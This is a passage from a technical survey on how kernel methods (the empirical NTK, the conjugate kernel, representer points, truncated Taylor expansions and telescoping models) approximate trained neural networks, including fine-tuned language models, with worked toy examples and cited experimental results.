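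The formula also implies that if the gradients at a new input remain orthogonal to all the training gradients throughout training, the network's output there stays at its initial value, because every term of the sum is zero. Bell's dissertation states this as a theorem and uses it to detect inputs unlike the training data. Guo, He and Morel's work on stochastic training likewise connects failures outside the training distribution with tangent-feature directions that the training data do not cover. How far a network extrapolates therefore depends on which gradient directions new inputs share with the training inputs.

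Those gradients also change as the network learns, which weakens Domingos's doubt about representations. The architecture determines which gradients are possible, but the data and labels determine the training path, and so which of them enter the kernel. The kernel of Lin's modular-addition network came to contain the waves of the sum only during training, yet the network satisfies the path formula as well as any network with a fixed kernel does.

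## Proofs about kernels built from the final weights

A kernel computed at the final weights requires only the finished network, not the parameters from every training step that the path formulas need. Because it carries no information about how training built up each prediction, writing the prediction as a sum over training examples requires a separate proof. Several such proofs exist, but they rely on conditions that many trained networks don't meet.

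### The network as a linear function of its own features

Most networks end in a linear layer. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations of the last hidden layer, the output is $f(x)=W\cdot h(x)+b$. Its derivative with respect to $W$ is $h(x)$ and its derivative with respect to $b$ is 1, so the tangent features are

$$\phi(x)=\big(h(x),\,1,\,\nabla_{\text{earlier layers}}f(x)\big).$$

Courtois and colleagues point out that the coefficients $a=(W,b,0,\dots,0)$ then give $a\cdot\phi(x)=f(x)$ for every input, so a linear function of the tangent features always reproduces the network exactly. Because the coefficients are zero for the earlier layers' parameters, the same function is also linear in the features of the CK, if these include the constant 1. In the toy network $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ at $a=2$, $b=1$, the tangent features of a positive input are $(x,2x)$, and the coefficients $(2,0)$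 give the output $2x$.

The copy is just the network's own last layer, so we can't learn anything about training from its existence. But the copy's existence implies that if a network classifies every training example correctly, some linear classifier on the tangent features can too. Courtois and colleagues checked this on their task of separating a circle from a disc. A support vector machine trained on the tangent features and the labels made no errors, and its boundary closely matched the network's.

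A linear copy of the network is a kernel machine only if its coefficient vector $a$ is a weighted sum of the training examples' features, $\sum_i\alpha_i\phi(x_i)$, and it may not be. We can always split $a$ into such a sum and a remainder $a_\perp$ that is orthogonal to every training example's features. The remainder contributes nothing on the training inputs, so a kernel machine without it still matches the network on all the training data. At a new input $x$, its prediction is off by $a_\perp\cdot\phi(x)$. Suppose a network computes $2h_1+3h_2$ from two hidden units, and the second unit had zero activation on every training example, so its weight of 3 is left over from initialization. A CK surrogate can reproduce only $2h_1$. Where both units have activation 1, it predicts 2 and the network outputs 5.

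This problem is less serious for the CK than for the eNTK. A last hidden layer with 500 units gives 501 features with the constant, so 501 training examples with linearly independent features can produce any coefficient vector, which guarantees that an exact sum over examples exists. The eNTK has one feature per parameter, usually far more than there are examples, so the training features usually cannot span the feature space and this guarantee does not apply.

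Even when a kernel model can copy the network, fitting may not find that copy. For the CK, an unpenalized fit to the network's outputs does find it, given enough independent examples. A fit to the labels instead minimizes the loss, and the network may not be the minimizer. If the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its last layer always lowers the cross-entropy, so the unpenalized fit has no finite solution. Adding a penalty gives the fit a finite solution and can make that solution the network itself.

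### Representer points

Yeh and colleagues assume that training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on the last layer, $\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\lambda\|W\|^2$, where the output is $W\cdot h(x)$. If training ends at a stationary point, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i'\,h(x_i)+2\lambda W=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_ih(x_i),\quad \alpha_i=-\frac{\ell_i'}{2\lambda n}.$$

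As before, $\ell_i'$ is the loss derivative for example $i$. Multiplying by $h(x)$ gives

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,h(x_i)\cdot h(x),$$

which is a kernel machine with the CK and constant weights. The penalty has forced $W$ into the span of the training features. The result doesn't require a global minimum, and the earlier layers can have any form. With the features held fixed and a convex loss, the penalized problem for $W$ is convex, so fitting a CK surrogate to the labels with the same penalty returns the network exactly.

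Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value. With cross-entropy loss, the weight of example $i$ for its labelled class is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives that class. Large weights therefore belong to examples whose labelled class still gets a low probability, including mislabelled examples.

Many networks do not satisfy the condition, because their training had no such penalty or stopped too early. For these networks, only the last layer has to be retrained. Yeh and colleagues start from its existing weights and refit it to the network's own outputs with the penalty added. For classifiers, they minimize the cross-entropy between the old and new class probabilities, which is a convex problem. Ordinary stochastic training rarely gets close enough to a stationary point, so they finish with a line search or a similar optimizer.

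The refitted copy can't match the network exactly, because each weight is now proportional to the remaining difference between their outputs. If the differences were all zero, the weights would be too. When the penalty is small, the differences are also small, and the weights come from dividing them by a small number. In the toy network, with the single training input $x=1$ and the loss $\tfrac12(a-2)^2+\lambda a^2$, a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ gives a last-layer weight of 1.67 instead of 2. With $\lambda=0.001$ it is 1.996, which comes from dividing a difference of 0.004 by 0.002. The weights are therefore sensitive to how precisely the optimizer has converged.

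Yeh and colleagues tested the refit on VGG-16, a convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With $\lambda=0.001$, the correlation between the network's class probabilities and those from the sum over examples was almost 1 on training and test images. Most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly reflects cases where the network was confident.

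The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticizes the method for using only the last hidden layer. Two inputs with the same activations in that layer receive identical explanations, even if the earlier layers processed them differently.

### Weight decay on every layer

A similar argument covers the full eNTK if the penalty applies to all the parameters. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derive it for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, and $\kappa$ is its number of weight layers. Differentiating $f(x;c\theta)=c^\kappa f(x;\theta)$ with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\theta=\kappa f(x)$. With the total loss $\sum_i\ell_i+\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$,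 a stationary point satisfies $\theta=-\frac1\lambda\sum_i\ell_i'\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. Substituting this into the identity gives

$$f(x)=-\frac{1}{\lambda\kappa}\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i'\,K_{\mathrm{eNTK}}(x,x_i).$$

The sum uses only the final kernel, and its weights do not depend on $x$, unlike those in Domingos's theorem. For the squared loss, it is kernel ridge regression on the labels with penalty $\lambda\kappa$. Suppose we train the toy network on $x=1$ with label 3 and $\lambda=1$. One stationary point is $a=b=\sqrt2$, where the output is $2x$. The kernel of the training input with itself is $a^2+b^2=4$, and $\kappa=2$, so ridge regression with penalty 2 gives the weight $3/(4+2)=0.5$. At $x=3$ the kernel value is 12, so the surrogate predicts 6, the same as the network, although we fitted it without using the network's outputs. With a penalty of zero, the surrogate would have fitted the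 label exactly and predicted 9 at $x=3$.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, trained a network with a hidden layer of 5,000 units on 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's test predictions when training included weight decay, but not when it didn't. Weight decay gradually erases the network's initial parameters, whose contribution otherwise persists and need not lie in the span of the training features.

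The derivation works at any width, but only if the network is homogeneous and training converges. Bias terms in the hidden layers break the homogeneity, as does tanh, a smooth nonlinearity that levels off at $-1$ and $1$. Lauditi and colleagues note that earlier experiments often found good agreement between networks and regression with the networks' final kernels, but that no complete theory explains when and why this happens.

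### Generalized representers

Yeh and colleagues' formula multiplies a weight that belongs to the training example by a similarity between that example and the new input. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, argue for this form from a set of axioms. Let $s(x_i,x)$ be the share of the prediction at $x$ that a method assigns to training example $i$. The axioms are:

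- The share changes continuously with $x$.
- An example with no effect on its own prediction has none on any other.
- If one example has no effect on another, the reverse also holds (provided both affect themselves).
- Multiplying the shares around any loop of training examples gives the same product in both directions.
- Every square table of shares between training examples has a non-negative determinant.

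Tsai and colleagues prove that these properties imply $s(x_i,x)=\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$ for some kernel $K$, and they call such explanations generalized representers. Their theorem allows any real weights $\alpha_i$, but the determinant condition excludes negative ones, because the determinant for a single example is $\alpha_iK(x_i,x_i)$, which is negative when $\alpha_i$ is. The condition seems too strong, since negative weights are useful in practice for marking examples that count against a prediction.

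The five axioms don't require the shares to describe the network, but a further axiom, efficiency, does so by requiring them to add up to $f(x)$. Efficiency can hold only if the network lies in the span of the kernel functions $K(x_i,\cdot)$. Tsai and colleagues consider this typical but note that a last layer's weights may lie outside the span. For such cases, they fit the kernel machine to the network's outputs with a penalty. This method recovers representer points when the kernel is the CK.

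They also propose two ways to get weights without this fit. One uses the negative loss derivative of the trained network on each example. For a homogeneous network at a stationary point with weight decay, these are the correct weights for the eNTK up to a constant factor. The other adds up each example's loss derivatives over training. In general, neither choice makes the shares add up to the prediction.

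The explicitly fitted weights were nevertheless the least useful for predicting the effect of deleting data. Tsai and colleagues retrained small convolutional networks without the examples that each method rated most harmful to a test prediction, then measured how much that prediction's score rose. With the final eNTK on MNIST, the average rise was 1.88 for the fitted weights, 2.41 for the final loss derivatives and 3.52 for the accumulated loss derivatives. The order was the same on CIFAR-10. Tsai and colleagues suggest that loss derivatives become less informative once training has converged.

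### The conjugate kernel as a truncated eNTK

Qadeer and colleagues ask how much a surrogate loses by using the CK in place of the eNTK. They split the full kernel as

$$K_{\mathrm{eNTK}}(x,x')=K_{\mathrm{CK}}(x,x')+E(x,x'),\qquad K_{\mathrm{CK}}(x,x')=1+h(x)\cdot h(x'),$$

where $E$ contains the contributions of all layers before the last. Every function that is linear in the CK's features is also linear in the eNTK's. An unpenalized eNTK fit therefore has a training error no larger than the CK's.

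Their bounds extend this comparison to test data. For regression they consider a smooth function $y(x)$ on an interval, with equally spaced training points and a test grid $\tau$ times as fine. If each surrogate's error rises or falls steadily between neighbouring training points, the eNTK's test error is at most $\sqrt{2\tau}$ times the CK's. In the other direction,

$$\|y-f_{\mathrm{CK}}\|_{\text{test}}\le\frac{\sqrt{2\tau}}{1-\beta}\,\|y-f_{\mathrm{eNTK}}\|_{\text{test}},$$

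where $\beta<1$ is an upper limit on the size of the eNTK's fitted values relative to the target values at the training points. A second theorem only requires the errors to have bounded slopes. It replaces the constants with $4\tau$ and $4\tau/(1-\beta)^2$ for squared errors and adds a term that shrinks as the training points become denser.

The bound on the CK's training error, on which the test bounds depend, is so weak that a model that always predicts zero satisfies it for every $\beta$. For example, if the eNTK fits the training data with a relative error of 1 percent, $\beta$ is at least 0.99995 and $1/(1-\beta)$ is about 20,000. The bound is then 200 times the size of the target, while the zero model's error equals the size of the target. If the eNTK fits the training data perfectly, $\beta=1$ and the theorems do not apply. The regression networks in the experiments had about 33,000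 parameters and 201 training points, so they were close to that case.

For classification with two inputs, Qadeer and colleagues bound the ratio of the two surrogates' test losses. One theorem assumes that the worst prediction within each cell of the training grid is at a corner. Another assumes that the scores have bounded slopes and that each test point shares its label with at least one corner of its cell. The constants in the second theorem omit a factor that appears in the supporting lemma and equals 6 for the grids in their experiments. Both theorems contain a factor that depends on the largest difference between the surrogates' scores at the training points, which is known only after fitting both surrogates.

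The nonlinearity matters because of the assumptions about slopes. The derivative of tanh is smooth, so both kernels have smooth features. ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1, so the eNTK's features from the earlier layers jump as the input changes. The CK uses the activations themselves, which have kinks but no jumps.

In their experiments, Qadeer and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units, on functions such as $e^{\sin(2\pi x)}$ and $\cos(e^{3x})$. With tanh, both kernels had clearly lower test errors than the networks, and the gap between the kernels was small by comparison. With ReLU, this advantage disappeared. The eNTK did worst of the three because it fitted the training points well but varied too much between them.

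Fitting the CK's features directly gave test errors several orders of magnitude lower than fitting weights on the Gram matrix, although the two are mathematically equivalent. Forming the Gram matrix squares the singular values of the feature matrix, so rounding errors have a much larger effect. Writing a surrogate as a sum over examples can therefore make it less accurate in practice.

Qadeer and colleagues also used the kernels to weight the terms of a loss function when training networks to solve Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. The average error was 9.2 percent with fixed weights, 6.3 percent with eNTK weights and 3.1 percent with CK weights. Training took 1.6, 6.1 and 2.3 hours, respectively. This shows that the CK can be useful in training, but it doesn't test it as a surrogate.

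Their language-model experiment used 359 tweets labelled as positive or negative. They either fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 or trained only a new classifier on its last hidden layer, as a CK surrogate does. Over 30 runs, full fine-tuning reached 86.7 percent test accuracy and the last-layer classifier 85.9 percent, with a standard error of 0.9 points for each. The gap was about 3 points for two larger models, Falcon 7B (91.8 and 88.9 percent) and Llama-2 7B (90.5 and 87.4 percent). These last-layer classifiers used the features of the original pre-trained models, so they are alternatives to the fine-tuned networks rather than surrogates for them. In a test closer to the surrogate setting, they interrupted fine-tuning and trained only the last layer for ten more epochs. On average, this did at least as well on test data as the fine-tuned model at the same point.

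### Why higher accuracy means lower faithfulness

Qadeer and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer as a cheap way to improve a network. For a surrogate, the same improvement is a departure from the network, and for the squared loss we can calculate its size. Let $g$ be the unpenalized kernel fit to the labels, with either kernel. The network $f$ is itself linear in the kernel's features, and least squares projects the labels onto the functions of that kind, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

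$$\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2=\sum_i\big(y_i-g(x_i)\big)^2+\sum_i\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2.$$

On the training data, the surrogate's mean squared error is lower than the network's by the mean squared difference between their predictions. If the network's error is 0.04 and the surrogate's is 0.01, the mean squared difference is 0.03, so the surrogate is closer to the labels than to the network it approximates.

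No such equality holds on test data, but the gap between the two errors sets a lower limit on how much the outputs differ. If the root-mean-square error is 0.2 for the network and 0.1 for the surrogate, the root-mean-square difference between their outputs must be at least 0.1. In the tanh experiments, both kernels had clearly lower errors than the networks, which is evidence that they were unfaithful. In the ReLU experiments, the errors were similar, but this doesn't show that the outputs agreed. Qadeer and colleagues did not compare the surrogates' outputs with the networks', although Engel and colleagues did so for the CK on image and language classifiers.

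The gain also depends on how well the network was trained. In the classification experiments, training stopped once a network reached 85 percent accuracy on its training data, or after 4,000 epochs, so the last layer still had plenty of room to improve. If training had instead reached a stationary point with a penalty on the last layer, refitting the CK with the same penalty would change nothing.

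### A Gaussian process centred on the network

Another construction keeps the network's prediction and uses the kernel only for its uncertainty. It starts from the linearized network around the final weights $\hat\theta$,

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\hat\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\hat\theta)\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

and treats $\theta$ as uncertain, with a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$. The outputs then form a Gaussian process, a model in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its mean is exactly $f(x;\hat\theta)$, because the average deviation from $\hat\theta$ is zero. If the distribution also takes account of the training inputs, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance at $x$ is

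$$v(x)=K(x,x)-k(x)^\top(\mathbf K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k(x),$$

where $K$ is the eNTK at $\hat\theta$ and $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training examples.

The mean matches the network's output exactly, but only because the construction includes that output as a separate term. It does not divide the prediction among the training examples, which instead reduce the variance. For the toy network at $a=2$, $b=1$, the variance at $x=3$ is 45 without any data. When $\sigma^2=1$, the training example at $x=1$ reduces it to $45-15^2/(5+1)=7.5$, regardless of that example's label.

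*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* uses this variance to score sets of training examples. The score is the increase in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at a test input when the set is left out. In the toy case it is $\tfrac12\ln(45/7.5)\approx0.90$. The score accounts for redundancy, since removing one of two near-duplicate examples barely raises the variance. Like any calculation with a fixed kernel, it ignores changes in the features. It also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish examples that support a prediction from examples that oppose it.

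One experiment tested whether the score finds training images known to have caused a prediction. The researchers put a small pattern in the corner of 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images wrong labels, so the trained network misclassified test images with the same pattern. For each such test image, there were 50 altered training images to find. The 50 images the method selected included essentially all of them. A method based on influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would affect the model, found 6 percent, and simply ranking images by the cosine similarity of their last-hidden-layer activations found 98.5 percent. This task favors any method that measures similarity in the network's own features, because the altered images share a pattern that the network learned to recognize.

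## Truncated expansions run beside the full network

A Taylor expansion approximates a network near given parameter values by a polynomial in the change of its parameters. A truncated expansion keeps only the first few terms, dropping the higher powers of that change. It still includes every layer, unlike the CK, which shortens the eNTK by leaving out layers. This simpler model can run beside the network, so that we can compare the two during training.

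### The expansion and its computation

Let $\theta_0$ be the starting parameters and $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$ the change since then. The expansion to order $k$ is

$$f^{(k)}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{j!}\,\frac{d^j}{dr^j}f(x;\theta_0+r\Delta)\Big|_{r=0}.$$

The formula only needs derivatives along the one direction $\Delta$, so it can be computed without a full table of derivatives. Building that table would be impractical, since the second derivatives of a single output would fill about 200 billion entries for a network with 447,000 parameters. A Jacobian-vector product instead computes how fast the outputs change as the parameters move in a given direction. Applying the operation to its own result gives the second derivative in that direction, and $k$ nested applications give all the terms up to order $k$. *Taylorized Training* (Bai, Krause and colleagues, 2020) used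 this method to train expansions up to order 4.

At order one, the sum is $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta$, and the model is the linearized network. Under plain gradient descent, $\Delta$ is always a weighted sum of the training examples' tangent features at $\theta_0$, so the change in output since the start of training is a kernel machine with the eNTK at $\theta_0$. From order two on, the model includes products of parameter changes, so its tangent features change during training and it has no fixed kernel. Higher orders are therefore mainly useful for measuring what a kernel model leaves out.

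The model $f(x)=w^2x$ from the one-step example shows how these approximations differ. Suppose $x=1$ and training moves $w$ from 1 to 2, so the output rises from 1 to 4. The linear expansion at $w=1$ gives $1+2\cdot1=3$, which is 1 too low. The second-order term adds the missing $1^2=1$, so the result is exact. If we instead use only first-order terms but expand again after every 0.1 change in $w$, each step underestimates the output by $0.1^2=0.01$. The ten steps together are 0.1 too low and give 3.9.

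Adding higher-order terms does not help when a parameter change moves a ReLU across its kink. For positive $x$, the toy network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ equals $abx$ near $a=2$, $b=1$. If $b$ changes to $-1$ while $a$ stays at 2, the network's output at $x=1$ is 0, but every Taylor expansion of first order or higher around the old parameters gives $-2$.

We can compare a truncated model with its network by evaluating the expansion at the network's final parameters or by training the truncated model separately. The first method tests whether the network's output changed almost linearly between the start and end of training. In the $w^2$ example with target 4, the linear model is $2w-1$ at $x=1$, which gives 3 at the network's final $w=2$. Trained separately, the linear model reaches $w=2.5$ and outputs exactly 4. It then matches the network's output even though its parameter is different, and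 the network itself would output 6.25 at $w=2.5$.

The linear expansion evaluated at the network's parameters also need not be a weighted sum over training examples, because the parameter change is a sum of gradients from many points along the training path. These gradients may lie outside the span of the training gradients at $\theta_0$.

### Training the truncated models

Bai and colleagues trained truncated models on CIFAR-10. They used two four-layer convolutional networks (CNNs), with 128 and 512 channels per layer, and two WideResNets, which are deeper convolutional networks with shortcut connections. Each network and its four expansions started from the same parameters and saw the same mini-batches, with the same random changes to the images and the same schedule of learning rates (step sizes). The initial learning rate was the largest they tried at which the full network trained stably.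 The final test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Architecture | Order 1 (linearized) | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow CNN | 41.3 | 61.6 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 81.6 |
| Wide CNN | 49.0 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 76.2 | 85.9 |
| Narrow WideResNet | 50.2 | 65.8 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 88.1 |
| Wide WideResNet | 55.3 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 91.7 |

The linearized models were 36 to 40 percentage points less accurate than their networks, and the order-4 models were 10 to 13 points less accurate. Most of the improvement came from adding the second-order term. Going from order 3 to order 4 raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 3 points, and Bai and colleagues leave open how close the models would come to the networks at higher orders. The narrow CNN was 40.3 points more accurate than its linearization, so the two must give different answers on at least 40.3 percent of the images.

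Bai and colleagues also compared the models' outputs directly. For each model, they combined the changes in all class scores on the test images since initialization into one long vector, then computed the cosine between the network's vector and the truncated model's. For the narrow CNN, after 80 epochs (passes through the training data) at a constant learning rate, the cosines for orders 1 to 4 were 0.62, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.83. A cosine ignores size, so it would still be 1 if one model's changes were all twice as large as the other's. Even after the best possible rescaling, a cosine of 0.83 leaves a difference 56 percent as large as the network's own change, compared with 79 percent for the linearized model (order 1).

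The order-4 model and the network reached fairly similar outputs, but their parameters moved in almost perpendicular directions. The cosine between their parameter changes was 0.08.

Settings that brought the approximations closer to the network also lowered the network's accuracy. In separate 100-epoch runs, reducing the narrow CNN's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the order-4 expansion's cosine from 0.87 to 0.93, but left the linearized model's at about 0.60 and cut the network's accuracy from 77 to 59 percent. Switching to the NTK parameterization, which makes the weights move less, raised the linearized model's cosine to 0.92, but the network then reached only 33 percent accuracy, so the close match is little evidence that kernels can approximate well-trained networks.

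### How the error depends on width

Bai and colleagues also prove a bound for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, the inputs have length 1, and training changes only the inner weights $w_r$. The outer weights $a_r$ stay at their random initial values of $+1$ or $-1$. Up to any fixed training time, the outputs of the network and the trained order-$k$ model differ by at most a constant times $m^{-k/2}$. This holds with high probability over the initial weights once $m$ is large enough.

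The exponent follows from a rough estimate. Each $w_r$ moves a distance of order $m^{-1/2}$, so expanding $\sigma$ to order $k$ leaves an error of order $m^{-(k+1)/2}$ per unit. Adding $m$ such errors and dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives $m^{-k/2}$. Making the network 100 times wider therefore divides the bound by 10 for a first-order expansion and by 10,000 for a fourth-order expansion.

The proof assumes squared loss, gradient flow and an infinite-width kernel whose Gram matrix on the training data is invertible. It also requires a nonlinearity with enough smooth derivatives, which excludes ReLU. The constant can grow exponentially with training time, so the theorem doesn't cover a whole training run, although earlier results for the linearized model do. Bai and colleagues consider the theorem relevant mostly to early training.

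The experiments used larger steps and a different parameterization, and width mattered much less than in the theorem. Going from 128 to 512 channels raised the order-4 cosine from 0.828 to 0.841. At the theorem's rate, quadrupling the width would divide the error by 16.

### Expanding again at every update

A single expansion usually gets worse as the parameters move away from where it was made. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, avoid this by making a new linear expansion at every update of the network and adding up the changes:

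$$\tilde f_T(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_{t-1})\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}).$$

They call this the telescoping model. All the $\theta_t$ come from the network's training run, so the model needs no separate training. With plain gradient descent, it is the discrete path formula discussed earlier. Jeffares and colleagues also derive versions for other optimizers. With momentum, for example, the kernel compares the test input's current gradient with training gradients from earlier steps.

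Each step's error is roughly proportional to the square of its length, as in the $w^2$ example. Dividing a straight path into $n$ equal steps therefore leaves a total error proportional to $1/n$. In a real network, the learning rate and the optimizer determine the steps, so they also determine how accurate the approximation is.

Jeffares and colleagues tested this with a three-layer fully connected ReLU network of width 200. They trained it on 1,000 MNIST images to distinguish 3s from 5s, using squared loss and either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. On 1,000 test images, they measured the average absolute difference between the network's output and each approximation. With small learning rates, the telescoping model's error was negligible and orders of magnitude lower than that of a single expansion around the initial parameters, evaluated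 at the network's current parameters. The error grew with the learning rate, and AdamW needed a smaller rate than SGD to keep the error low because it rescales the gradients, which leads to larger updates.

This is much better evidence of faithfulness than similar accuracy, because it compares outputs input by input. But the evidence comes from a small network and an easy task, and the telescoping model uses every intermediate set of parameters. The model also requires the gradients of all training and test examples at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues expect to be too computationally demanding for very large networks and datasets without further approximations.

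Small steps can interfere with what a researcher wants to study. Jeffares and colleagues also applied the model to grokking, in which a network's test performance improves long after it has fitted its training data. In one experiment, they had to use a lower learning rate than the original study to keep the approximation accurate, and the grokking then looked less extreme.

With squared loss, the telescoping model can express a prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term that depends on the initial outputs. As with the path formulas, these weights don't give the predictions that training on other labels would have produced, because different labels would also have changed the later kernels.

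### When the kernel settles

There would be no need to keep re-expanding if the kernel stopped changing at some point. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the eNTK of ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, as it trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). They measured the distance between the Gram matrices $\mathbf K$ and $\mathbf K'$ at two times as

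$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathbf K\mathbf K'^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathbf K\mathbf K^\top)}\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathbf K'\mathbf K'^\top)}},$$

which is zero if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

The kernel changed quickly in the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow, steady rate. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the usual learning-rate cuts later in training can't be the only reason for the slowdown.

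A first-order expansion may still become accurate enough to replace the network for the rest of training. Fort and colleagues trained the full network up to a chosen epoch, expanded it to first order there, and then trained only the linear model. When they switched after three or four epochs, the linear model's error was at most a third of the error of the kernel at initialization. When they switched after 30 to 90 epochs, its error essentially matched that of a network trained in full for 200 epochs.

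This result concerns error rates, not agreement on individual inputs, and the test is lenient. Fort and colleagues stopped the linear training where its test error was lowest, which favours the linear model. The full network has also done much of the learning by epoch 30 or 90. A surrogate that starts there includes the partly trained network's output as a fixed term, which it does not divide among the training examples.

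Fort and colleagues also checked whether large steps explain the linear model's early disadvantage. They continued training the full network from the same starting points with a very low learning rate, and it still did better than the linear model during the first few epochs, but not after that. So the linear model misses something early in training even when the network takes small steps. For a ResNet20 without batch normalization (a common way of rescaling activations), adding second-order terms lowered the error from every starting point, but the error varied with the starting epoch in the same way as with first-order terms alone.

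Another experiment put the parameters of trained linear models back into the full network, a WideResNet. The linear models became more accurate when they started from later epochs, but the network with their parameters did not improve. As with $w=2.5$ in the example above, a linear model can predict well at parameters where its expansion no longer approximates the network.

Jeffares and colleagues directly tracked the gradients of a ResNet-20. The gradients became more stable early in training, most clearly in the output layer, but some continued to change. When the network was pretrained on photographs of house numbers, the gradients in the hidden and output layers changed less and stabilized sooner, but those of the batch-normalization parameters changed more.

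### Fine-tuned language models

Language models are usually pre-trained at length on general text, then fine-tuned for a task. Fine-tuning often moves the parameters only a little, so a single expansion around the pre-trained parameters might be enough to approximate the fine-tuned model. If it is, the change that fine-tuning makes to an output is a sum over the fine-tuning examples. The pre-trained model's output remains a separate term, and the formula attributes none of it to the pre-training data.

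Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this with RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and turned each task into filling in a blank. For example, they added "It was ___" after each film review and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

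They counted a task as showing kernel behaviour if it met three conditions:

- Kernel regression with the eNTK at the pre-trained parameters reached at least 90 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linear expansion, evaluated at the fine-tuned parameters, recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The average relative distance between kernel entries before and after fine-tuning was below 2.

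Eight of the 14 tasks did so consistently over five random choices of training examples. The thresholds are generous. If fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60 to 90 percent, an expansion that reached 75 percent would pass, and a kernel would count as fixed even if all its entries doubled. Malladi and colleagues say they set the thresholds by hand, and they advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. The first two conditions also compare performance rather than individual outputs, so passing them doesn't establish faithfulness.

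The gap between the kernel and fine-tuning varies a lot between tasks. With 16 examples per class and SGD, the kernel reached 88.3 percent on the film-review task SST-2, compared with 89.0 percent for fine-tuning. On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, the kernel reached 56.0 percent and fine-tuning 80.3 percent. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the gap grew with more data, from about 8 points with 16 examples per class to about 12 with 64.

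When Malladi and colleagues put a new classifier on top of the model instead of using a fill-in-the-blank prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points with the prompt. Their theory may explain why. It assumes that a wide enough pre-trained model, given a suitable prompt, already solves the task almost perfectly. The loss derivatives then start close to zero, and fine-tuning only has to make small changes, so the expansion stays accurate and the kernel stays nearly fixed. A new classifier generally starts with larger errors.

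The kernel consistently failed on five tasks, and Malladi and colleagues suspect poor prompts. The TREC prompt only put a blank and a colon in front of the question. In SNLI and the similar task MNLI, putting the answer "Maybe" between the two sentences made the text ungrammatical. This explanation fits the theory, but some results on sentence pairs remain puzzling. The kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI even though the pre-trained model did much better than chance on them. It could also solve two other tasks on which the pre-trained model was close to guessing.

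The kernel also depends on the optimizer. Adam's early updates depend mostly on the signs of the gradients, so Malladi and colleagues derive the kernel $\nabla f(x)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(x'))$ for this stage. It is not symmetric. With the toy network's tangent features, (1, 2) at $x=1$ and (3, 6) at $x=3$, it gives 3 when $x=1$ and $x'=3$, and 9 when the inputs are swapped. They also cite a proof that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large. On the news task AG News, kernel regression worked, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. They attribute this to the learning rate, since the one that gave the best accuracy was too large for the linear approximation.

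Later work sometimes takes the approximation as a starting point. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses it for changes to a single weight matrix and cites earlier experiments as support for pre-trained language models. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, try to enforce it instead. They add a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ that keeps the parameters near their pre-trained values. They then bound the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and a linearized model on the training data after time $t$:

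$$\|f_t-\bar f_t\|\le2L^2\varepsilon\Big(1+\frac{4L'\varepsilon}{\lambda}\Big)\Big(t-\frac{1-\exp(-\lambda t)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

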